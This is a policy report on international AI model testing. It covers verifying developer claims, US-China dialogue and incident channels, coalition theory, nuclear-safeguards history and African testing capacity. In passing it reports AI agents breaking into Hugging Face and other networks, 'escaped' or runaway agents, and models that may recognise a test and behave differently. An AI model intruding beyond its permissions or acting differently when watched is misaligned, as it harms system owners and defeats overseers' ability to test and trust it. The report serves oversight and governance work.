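Cooperation lasts longer if partners can detect cheating, and some promises about testing are easy to check. An institute knows whether and when it received a model. It can also check whether that was the model the company released, if the company lets both sides compute a digital fingerprint of the weights. This is a short code that changes if the file is altered, so matching codes show that two files are the same without revealing their contents. The fingerprint would not cover the instructions and filters around the model, which the institute would have to compare separately.

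An auditor with access to the logs could confirm that a company ran the tests it described, as many times as it claimed, and that it published the failures along with the successes. An evaluator inside the company could compare the incidents staff recorded with the ones the company reported to governments. In the Medicare case, such an evaluator could have noticed in mid-August that OpenAI had recorded an intrusion and that no Australian agency knew about it.

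Searching for incidents that nobody has recorded is much harder. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past runs, which covered about 50 petabytes of data and used about 7,000 specialised processors. CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million would pay for at most 20 days of such a review. An outside verifier would have to sample the data or rely on the developer's own search tools, which might miss incidents the developer had not thought to look for.

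Verification also can't show that a test was good enough. An auditor can confirm that a developer spent 2.5 million tokens on each task and found nothing dangerous, but not what the model would have done with 100 million. Logs don't prove that the model behaved normally either, since it may have recognised the test. If a company promised to stop when risks exceed its own threshold, the auditor can check the measurement against that threshold, but the company can still set the threshold high.

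Undisclosed models are probably the largest gap in testing. An institute that tests only what a developer submits would not have known to ask for the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator inside the company might have known, if the contract gave access to every training run, not just the next product. But even the same access as an employee might not be enough, since most employees of a large company don't know about all of its projects.

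## Whether the United States and China can cooperate on testing

Britain is the closest US partner in testing, but it can't be sure that American developers have disclosed every model to its testers. The United States and China trust each other much less than the United States and Britain do. But an agreement that leaves out either country will miss many frontier models.

The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, so CAISI could test GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without permission. Chinese testers can't do the same with Mythos. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to it, and no Chinese institution was in Project Glasswing, which grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries.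 If both governments opened their companies' models to each other's testers, China would gain a lot, while the US would mainly get earlier access to models it could soon download anyway. A realistic agreement would therefore have to cover something less than model access, such as testing methods or warnings about accidents.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, about six weeks after Britain and the US signed their memorandum. The talks produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US export controls on AI chips.

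Accounts of why the talks stalled differ. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both delegations for relying on generalists instead of institutions that could evaluate models. The second account better fits what is known about the delegations, because neither government put people who test models in charge. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both policy officials who specialised in technology, led the US delegation. The foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science and industry ministries.

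The Geneva channel did not continue after the US presidency changed hands in January 2025. Before leaving office, Joe Biden agreed with Xi Jinping that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander see this agreement as a model for later understandings, because neither side made its restraint depend on the other's.

The US negotiated separately with Britain and China in the same spring, but only the talks with Britain led to joint tests. Limiting talks to two governments evidently isn't enough to produce joint tests if they don't trust each other.

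Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject at their Beijing summit in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that they had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was keener, and spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

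### The September agreement in two versions

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). The article, citing Reuters, adds that the two sides did not discuss US export controls on advanced chips. So they had already separated AI safety from the chip dispute, which they failed to do in Geneva.

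After the summit, each government described the agreement in its own words. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) includes the White House text. Al Bayan quotes a Chinese spokesperson on the terminology, and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

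| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |

The disagreement over the name is harmless, but it shows that the governments had no common text. More importantly, neither government described the dialogue as covering model testing. They also left the incident channel largely undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

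Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). American officials were warier. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the US was far ahead. If he believes this, he is likely to see any Chinese proposal to restrict dangerous models as an attempt to catch up.

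### Whether the November exchange took place

The clearest official reference to testing came in Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep humans in command of the technology. EconoTimes reports that China's public summary listed neither subject, so testing may have been mainly an American agenda item.

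Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In a vaguer version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control".

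Even the American version is about how armed forces use AI and does not commit anyone to test a model. A general could comply by approving an AI system's recommendation without examining it.

It is not publicly known whether officials exchanged testing practices in November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December, though they did disclose other meetings held in November. Their officials discussed farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026), and two military working groups also met, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Because the governments disclosed these meetings, it is somewhat less likely that they held a session on AI, although they could have kept one quiet.

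The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting. If that is right, the two governments kept their promise, but nothing suggests that testers compared methods in Shenzhen. Some websites have reported that the United States and China signed a "pact" or "accord" on AI, but neither government has published one.

### Who tests models in China

China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The body with the closest name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts presented around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Asia Society describes it as a network of existing institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and institutes at Tsinghua University. The association does not test models, but several of its members do.

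The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, a Chinese group that promotes contact between safety researchers in both countries. A companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), reports tests of recent models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The researchers set a red line for intolerable danger and a yellow line as an early warning. None of the models crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. These results are now old, but Western testers would recognise most of the categories.

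The Chinese government has its own list of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 and updated in September 2025. The second version covers loss of control and misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it grades risks by severity. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. The United States and China could therefore start from overlapping lists, although they might still disagree about how dangerous a particular test score is.

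Unlike the US, China also requires developers to undergo security assessments before they offer generative AI to the public. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, explains that regulators built this system of registration and testing mainly to control the content AI produces online. China therefore has the legal power to require testing, which CAISI lacks, but it developed that power to control political content rather than to address risks such as pathogens. Chinese approval of a model is thus weak evidence that anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities.

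China is also outside the Network. Its testers can read the Network's published guidance, but they did not take part in the joint exercises where members discovered why their scores differed. China prefers to work through the UN and its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted the organisation at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025. It may appeal to countries outside the Network, but American developers are unlikely to give unreleased models to a body based in Shanghai, and the US government, which rejects global governance, is unlikely to encourage them to.

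### Officials with expertise and officials with authority

Even if both leaders want to cooperate, they have to decide whom to send. Few people can both evaluate a frontier model and make commitments for their government, a difficulty Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap".

If the two delegations wanted to agree on when a model's hacking ability is dangerous enough to warrant a warning, testers from CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could probably agree on a task and how often a model would have to complete it. But CAISI can't make OpenAI report the result, nor can the Shanghai laboratory make Moonshot AI report it. Bessent and He Lifeng could agree that their governments will warn each other, but they would need someone else to tell them whether the task measures what they care about.

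On the American side, Bessent has the president's confidence and leads the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations. His staff is small, however, and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but sending an intelligence agency to a first meeting on cooperation would be awkward. CAISI has more experience testing models than any other part of the US government, but it also publishes critical assessments of Chinese models, so Chinese officials may not see it as neutral.

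The Chinese foreign ministry can speak for China abroad but cannot direct the security services or the industrial ministries. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services, has more power at home. Inviting some of China's experts is also harder in practice because the US put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025.

This gap is only part of the explanation, because the US and Britain hadn't clearly divided responsibilities either, and their institutes still tested models together. They could improvise because their governments already shared secrets. Rivals need explicit permission for each exchange, so they have a greater need to know who can give it.

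### Proposals for the talks

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer for its own security, regardless of what the other does. Talks between them would let them share some methods and learn what the other is doing. He considers binding agreements a bonus, and he doesn't ask either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can ask how they test for it, and would learn something even from vague answers.

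Parallel action seems the most realistic proposal because it doesn't depend on either government acting in good faith. But a government that understands a risk may still not act on it. It could run excellent tests and then release a dangerous model because it feared losing the race. Parallel action works best where safety requires little sacrifice, as with most testing, and worst where it means delaying an important model. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough.

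*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more self-interested argument from former US officials that talks would give the US insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The officials are probably right, but their Chinese counterparts can reason the same way, and each side will say less if it thinks the other is looking for weaknesses.

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly to discuss hacking, weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to stop releasing open models. Other American analysts want more. Paul Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and modestly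 constrain America's. Such limits would reduce the danger more than meetings would, but each side would have to check the other's unreleased models, which neither currently allows.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh make a narrower proposal, which they call provisional. Each country would tell the other about urgent accidents, thefts of models and misuse by criminals or terrorists. The State Department could run the American end with CAISI's help, possibly with a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. The foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration could do the same in China. This pairing is a sensible way to combine expertise with authority.

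Past experience suggests that a phone line alone isn't enough. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence ministries' line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and a runaway AI agent could finish its task in that time. Karson and Koh therefore want civilians to run the channel and use it routinely between emergencies.

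Excluding attacks that one side clearly attributes to the other's government keeps accusations out of the channel, but a country under attack may not know at first who is responsible. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers. A quick explanation from the US would have been very valuable, though the officials might not have believed it.

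A government can use the channel to share only what it knows, and OpenAI was slow to discover and report the Medicare breach. The breach might not have met the threshold in Karson and Koh's definition, which covers events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. A lower threshold would provide more early warnings, but it would also require each government to admit embarrassing failures to a rival more often.

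The US could instead offer China better AI chips in return for stricter testing. China wants advanced chips, the US controls many of them, and receiving them would give China a reason to keep its promise.

Sheehan argues against such a trade because making AI safe takes sustained effort on problems that keep changing, and a government won't make that effort if it agreed only reluctantly. China could also relax its testing after the chips arrived. The US would have trouble detecting this and could not easily take the chips back. More chips would also help China train the powerful models that the testing is meant to make safer. The offer may also be worth less than it seems. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, as it tried to build its own.

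The trade is also politically unlikely. The Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. McGuire, who favours strict export controls, thinks the US can maintain them and still cooperate on safety, and the September talks are modest evidence that he's right.

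### What rivals could share without helping each other too much

A test that reveals what a model can do may also help someone make a more capable one. Sheehan suggests accepting small gains in capability for the sake of safety. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks the US should want even its adversaries to use it. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the principle seems sound.

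*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether cooperation in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds that shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) may be suitable for cooperation. The table applies similar questions to testing.

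| What one country shares | What the other could gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for designing tests | Little, since the Network has published many | Low |
| Incident categories and a form for warnings | A way to tell accidents from attacks | Low |
| Test results on released models | Some idea of the testers' skill | Low to moderate |
| Tools and prompts for elicitation | Better performance from its own models | High |
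| Hard test questions and simulated networks | Training material, possibly weapons knowledge | High |
| Test results on unreleased models | The size of its rival's lead and the attacks to prepare for | High |

Chinese and American testers can safely discuss test design because it concerns how to measure a model rather than what the model did. They could compare how many times they run a task, how they look for cheating and how they handle a model that recognises the test. Most of these methods are already public, so the main benefit would be learning whether the other side actually uses them.

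Simulated networks are risky to share because they could be used to train models to hack as well as to test them. Developers often train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and a network that scores attacks automatically could supply both the tasks and the scores. Giving a rival a copy of Zero Energy could save it months of work and help it train a model that is better at hacking. The thresholds for passing a test can also be sensitive. The US classifies its hacking benchmark partly because, as Asia Society explains, the thresholds could reveal information about offensive and defensive operations.

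Incident categories are probably the most useful thing to agree on early. The two governments could define an escaped agent, a stolen model and an attack by criminals without describing any real system. Either government could then send a short warning that covers what happened, when, which computers are affected, whether it is still going on and whom to call, with no need to explain how the model works.

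However, even a short warning can reveal something the sender would rather keep secret. If an American agent accidentally broke into a Chinese government network, an honest warning would help China find and fix the vulnerability. US intelligence agencies might prefer to leave it unfixed so they could use it themselves. The company that warned Australia had no such interest. A channel between rival governments would work only if their leaders decided in advance that preventing a misunderstanding is worth losing an occasional secret.

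It's also unclear which danger to discuss first. MacCarthy and Schonander include hacking on their list, and the agreed alert channel would probably deal mostly with it. But each country hacks the other, so it is the riskiest subject to be candid about. Asia Society thinks it may be easier to make progress on weapons of mass destruction, because neither government wants third parties to learn how to make them. The US already has suitable experts, since its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The two countries could discuss, without sharing the test questions or answers, how to check whether a model helps a novice build such weapons.

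### Two parties or many

Karson and Koh prefer a two-party channel because the US and China lead in frontier AI, and each additional government brings its own agenda and slows things down. Their argument is convincing for an emergency between the two countries. A Chinese official who wants to know whether an American AI agent is attacking a power station needs an answer from the US, and going through a larger group such as the G20 would delay it.

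A warning line between the United States and China would leave out other countries, where accidents also happen. Australia, the country that most needed a warning in the summer of 2026, would not have been on it. Many countries use both American and Chinese models, but the two governments could exchange warnings for years without telling anyone else what they had learned.

A larger group seems better for work on testing methods. The Network already has guidance and has experience comparing results, and other members could do some of the work if American and Chinese officials stopped speaking to each other. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that China is not a member. Admitting it would be difficult while CAISI has been told to defend US interests in the Network, and other members might speak less freely with Chinese officials present.

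China could take part in a useful comparison without joining the Network. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could run one of the Network's tests on an open-weight model and publish its settings, logs and scores. The Network's members could then investigate any differences from their own results. Nobody would need access to an unreleased model or a secret test. The comparison would reveal little about the most dangerous systems, but it would show whether American and Chinese test scores are comparable.

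## Whether two-country agreements lead to a wider system

Testers can publish a comparison on a public model without anyone's permission, but they need an agreement to share unreleased models and secret tests. So far, the agreement between Britain and the United States has produced the most sharing of this kind. People disagree about whether it helps or hinders a wider system.

Two-country agreements could lead to a wider system or make one harder to establish. If two institutes work out methods and show that they can share secrets safely, other governments may join because it is easier than starting from nothing. But the few people who can test a frontier model may be busy with their existing partner, the partners may guard their access as a privilege, and governments that already have what they need may lose interest in anything larger.

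### What the theories predict

No outside authority can enforce an agreement between countries, so each member has to be better off staying in than leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two mathematical models of such agreements, and in both the agreements achieved little when many countries shared the resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up the result by describing agreements as "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

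As a simplified example, suppose there are 20 countries, and testing models thoroughly and publishing the results uses resources worth 10 units. Each country that does this gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. No country will test alone, because it would lose 6. If three countries agree to test together, each gets a benefit of 12 and uses 10, a net gain of 2. If one left, the other two would get only 8 each by continuing to test, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its net gain. The prospect of losing that gain keeps all three in the agreement.

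A fourth country has no reason to join, because it would gain 16 − 10 = 6 as a member but 12 as an outsider. The agreement therefore stays at three members, although each country would gain 70 if all 20 tested. If the benefit is only 0.55, testing is worthwhile only with at least 19 members, so almost every country joins, but each member gains just 0.45. In this model, the agreement attracts many members only when each gains little from it.

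The numbers are invented, and the number of countries that can cooperate fully depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that three countries are too many for full cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others.

The theory fits published testing methods better than it fits access to unreleased models. Anyone can use UK AISI's free software without contributing, but nobody could benefit that way from its early access to Mythos 5. The group with access is small because developers and the US government keep out countries that would join if they could.

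Trade economists have argued since the early 1990s over a similar question, whether trade deals among a few countries are "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for free trade worldwide. *Regionalism versus Multilateralism* (Bhagwati, 1992) is a classic text in this debate. A regional deal can make outsiders want the same terms, but it can also satisfy the exporters who would otherwise have lobbied for a worldwide deal.

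*21st Century Regionalism* (Baldwin, 2010) describes a different outcome in trade, where regional deals supplied the deeper rules that modern trade needed while the World Trade Organization was busy with other things. A wider body can therefore survive while governments do the new work elsewhere. This is a realistic risk for the Network, which could keep publishing guidance on question-and-answer tests while two or three governments test the dangerous agents among themselves.

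Political scientists have also questioned whether small agreements need to merge. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe climate policy as a "regime complex", a loosely connected set of arrangements with no single system above them. It includes UN treaties, development banks and deals between two countries, such as the one between Norway and Indonesia. They think such a set can adapt more easily than a single system but still has to meet standards such as coherence, effectiveness and accountability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI governance may develop in the same way.

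AI testing already looks like a regime complex, with the UK-US partnership, the Network, the EU's AI Act and the UN panel existing side by side. This arrangement does worst on accountability, since a Kenyan official who thinks a model was badly tested, for example, has no body to complain to.

### The arithmetic of scale

If every pair of governments in a group of n signs its own agreement, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 agreements. If the others each sign only with one central government, the hub, n − 1 agreements are enough. The Network has ten members, and 22 governments, counting the European Commission, had joined the Call for Control by 22 September 2026.

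| Governments | Agreements if every pair signs | Agreements with one hub | Left if one government quits the full web | Left if the hub quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 | 0 |
| 22 | 231 | 21 | 210 | 0 |

Agreements also take up staff. If each one needed a specialist at both institutes, every institute in a group of 22 would need 21 specialists to deal with its partners. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports that the new institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, so hardly anyone would be left to test models. Separate agreements between every pair of countries are therefore impractical in groups of more than a handful.

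Using a hub avoids all that work but gives the hub a lot of power. It decides whom to admit, negotiates with its partners one at a time, and sees everyone's results while each partner sees only its own. If it withdraws, the others have no agreements with each other. In a group of ten, the remaining nine would need eight new agreements to connect through another hub.

Another member could replace a hub only if it could supply what the hub did. Britain coordinates the Network, and Canada or Singapore could probably take over that role, because the methods are published. The United States is the hub for access to models, and no other member could replace it. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, every ally lost access to them at once, and agreements among the allies would not have helped.

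### How American nuclear inspections became international

Two-country agreements on nuclear inspection did turn into a wider system. In nuclear policy, "safeguards" are the accounts and inspections used to check that a country isn't diverting material to weapons. The term has a different meaning for AI models.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency for the peaceful use of atomic energy, but the US did not wait for it. In 1954 Congress changed the law to allow nuclear cooperation with other countries, and in May 1955 Turkey signed the first agreement under the new law. By the end of 1959 the US had agreements with 42 countries, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The US and the Soviet Union were competing for friends, and both offered research reactors. American agreements generally came with American safeguards, but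 most were written with the expectation that the US would eventually hand these over to the new agency.

At first the two-country agreements left the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with little to do. When it started work in 1957, it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", as Fischer wrote in an article for its bulletin. Many members of the US Congress preferred to supply nuclear material to other countries directly, because Congress could then decide who got it. At a hearing almost five years after the agency's founding, a congressional committee still saw it as an open question whether to give the IAEA a major role.

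Western Europe was a clearer case of a bloc. In 1958 the US agreed that EURATOM, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, could inspect its own members. Robert McKinney, the American governor on the IAEA's board, warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished", but the State Department cared more about tying West Germany to its neighbours. As a result, IAEA safeguards did not apply in most of Western Europe until 1978.

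Japan helped the agency get started. In January 1959 the board voted 16 to 2 to approve safeguards for a Japanese research reactor and its Canadian uranium. General rules for reactors of up to 100 megawatts followed in 1961. These were lenient, and inspected countries could reject any inspector and normally got at least a week's notice. The US also let the agency practise on four American reactors.

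The US then decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended agreements except those with EURATOM. Fischer writes that every partner except Japan objected strenuously, because they knew the American inspectors and got on with them, while an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. But many agreements were due for amendment, and the partners still needed American fuel and equipment, so they gave in. In September 1963 Japan became the first to transfer its American-supplied plants to IAEA safeguards, including two large reactors and eleven smaller installations.

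The Soviet Union had sided with the critics of safeguards until June 1963, when it began to support safeguards. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was concern about West Germany's nuclear programme. A stronger agency made it more likely that IAEA inspectors would work in West Germany, though the Soviets had no guarantee of this. The IAEA links its growth in the mid-1960s to the American transfers and the change in Soviet policy.

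| | June 1964 | June 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with safeguards agreements | 11 | 32 |
| Reactors covered | 36 | 78 |

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, it required members without nuclear weapons to put virtually all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The agency already had trained inspectors and a tested set of rules. EURATOM's members and Japan still refused to ratify until they knew the terms of the safeguards, and EURATOM kept its own inspectors alongside the IAEA's.

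Both predictions came true, in different places. The agreements with Japan and others became part of a wider system, while EURATOM held out for two decades. The main reasons for the difference were that most partners had signed agreements that anticipated the transfer, and that their main supplier was willing to insist on it. Trust mattered less, since most partners distrusted the IAEA when they accepted it.

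The AI agreements seem to lack such a clause. The British summary of the 2024 memorandum mentions forming similar partnerships with other countries, but it does not mention handing any testing over to a wider body.

### Where AI differs

The American government controlled nuclear exports and could attach conditions to every shipment, but frontier models belong to private companies. Washington showed in June 2026 that it can stop a company from sharing a model abroad, but it has no general power to force a company to share one. To copy the nuclear transfer, it would have to get each developer's consent or pass a law.

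Reactors also needed new fuel, so the supplier could keep insisting on inspections. An open-weight model needs no resupply once someone has downloaded it. Models that customers use over the internet are more like reactors, because the developer can cut off access at any time. A government with a large market could make testing a condition of that access, but only as long as developers don't release equally capable models openly.

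Nuclear inspectors were able to agree on what to measure, but AI testers have no comparable measure of a model's dangerous abilities. The IAEA's first inspection of a reprocessing plant, in 1967, involved ten tons of spent fuel, and less than 0.3% of the nuclear material was unaccounted for.

Speed is another problem, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes. More than eight years passed between the agreement with Turkey and the first transfer, by Japan. Eight years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-2, a text generator trivial by today's standards. The review also contrasts the lack of international agreement about AI's risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. The hacking incidents of 2026 alarmed many governments but produced nothing like that unity.

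### What the AI agreements have produced so far

The work between Britain and the US helped the Network. Together with Singapore, their institutes ran the Network's first joint exercise before its founding meeting, and other members can use UK AISI's testing software for free. The Network's guidance also draws heavily on an American draft.

It is less clear that the Network grew out of the two-country agreement. Governments had discussed joint work on testing at Bletchley five months before Britain and the US signed their memorandum, and the leaders at Seoul agreed to link their institutes only seven weeks after the signing. They would probably have done so without the memorandum. It gave the Network methods and experienced staff, but the idea of linking institutes came from the summits.

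Some evidence also suggests that two-country agreements are taking up the experts' time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines each member's role in the three joint exercises and finds no published exercise after July 2025. Since then, Britain has signed agreements with Australia and Germany and has tested Kimi K3 with the US. This fits the pessimistic prediction but doesn't prove it, because the Network also finished its first guidance document in that time, and its members may have run unpublished exercises.

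Some members gained testing capacity. Australia and the EU ran hacking tests alongside Britain in the third exercise. Singapore ran the models for both language exercises, and in July 2026 its institute published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, according to UK AISI. Singapore doesn't build frontier models, which shows that a country can become a serious tester without developers of its own. But it is rich and well staffed, and it took part from the first exercise, so poorer countries that join later can't easily copy it.

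Kenya gained less from the three exercises. The published accounts describe no test in which its team ran the models. Working on Kiswahili answers is useful experience, but it doesn't teach anyone how to build a simulated network or draw out a model's hidden abilities. None of the exercises gave any member an unreleased model, so the larger group has gained the small group's methods but not its access.

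Rules have spread even less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that jurisdictions below the top rank in AI address much the same subjects in similar terms, based on the same few international texts. But they differ on almost everything else, including which models their rules cover. Of the seventeen that define these models, only the EU and South Korea use both a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. A developer could be required to test a model in one jurisdiction but not in another, even though both governments use the same vocabulary.

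*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that two-country agreements and regional blocs weaken common rules, criticises "small cliques", and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. The criticism about exclusion is fair for unreleased models. But there is little reason to think the UN would be testing models if Britain and the US had never signed their agreement. The US opposes international control of AI for its own reasons, and Britain promoted a wider agreement at the G20 despite its agreement with the US.

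### Countries without developers or testers

Kenya has joined almost every arrangement open to it. It is the only African member of the Network, and it signed the Call for Control in September 2026. The next day it signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on training, research, public services, and AI safety and evaluation. KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration* reports that one aim is to strengthen Kenya's capacity to help evaluate new technologies. Kenya also wants to lead an African initiative on AI safety, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

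iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) notes that neither side announced funding, computing power or a timeline for the agreement. It also reports that, the same month, Anthropic said someone in Kenya had used its model Claude to write batches of 50 political posts ahead of the 2027 election. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved or that the posts had reached genuine users. Kenya had to rely on the company for both findings, which illustrates why it needs capacity of its own.

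A direct agreement with a developer could still give Kenya something the Network can't, because the developer owns the models. But Kenya would negotiate alone with a company it can't easily replace or punish. Its national AI policy was still a draft in September, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, so it has no law to rely on if Anthropic does less than it promised. Kenya has tried to reduce this dependence by dealing with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and others too.

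Some Africans doubt that frontier testing is the right priority. Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) distinguishes what a model can do from what happens when a bank, hospital or ministry uses it. A credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of loans, and a medical translation system may fail in an untested language. A model could pass every test for hacking and weapons and still cause both problems. Orembo, who serves on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, accepts that frontier risks are a legitimate concern but thinks the focus on them crowds out other harms.

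This is a good reason for Kenya to spend its first money on testing systems that Kenyans already use. That work requires no unreleased models or classified knowledge, and local staff would have an advantage over testers in London. Frontier models still matter to Kenya, because a model that can break into a simulated company network could also be used against a Kenyan bank. But Kenya can get early warning of such models only from others.

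Other governments made similar complaints at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Orembo reports that a Pakistani delegate objected to a small group of countries and companies writing the safety standards. South Africa, which also signed the Call for Control, asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. India, which has joined neither the Network nor the Call, has stressed fair access to computing power and data. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to "institutional readiness".

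*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes one institute for Africa, with access to enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Small countries could then share a team that none of them could afford alone, and each would need only one link, to the institute. The institute would also be a more attractive partner for UK AISI than dozens of separate governments. It would still have to persuade developers to give it models, and its members would have to agree on who pays. Some countries are acting alone in the meantime. Eswatini has launched a standards centre that aims to reduce dependence on outside assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

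### Certifying countries instead of companies

A mixed system would leave testing to national bodies and add international checks on those bodies. The most detailed proposal of this kind is from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They want governments to create an International AI Organization that sets minimum standards and certifies countries, not companies. It would work in four steps:

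1. Governments agree on minimum rules for developing and testing advanced civilian AI.
2. Each country passes laws that apply these rules, and its own regulator enforces them.
3. The organisation checks whether the laws and the regulator are good enough, and certifies the country if they are.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling them AI chips.

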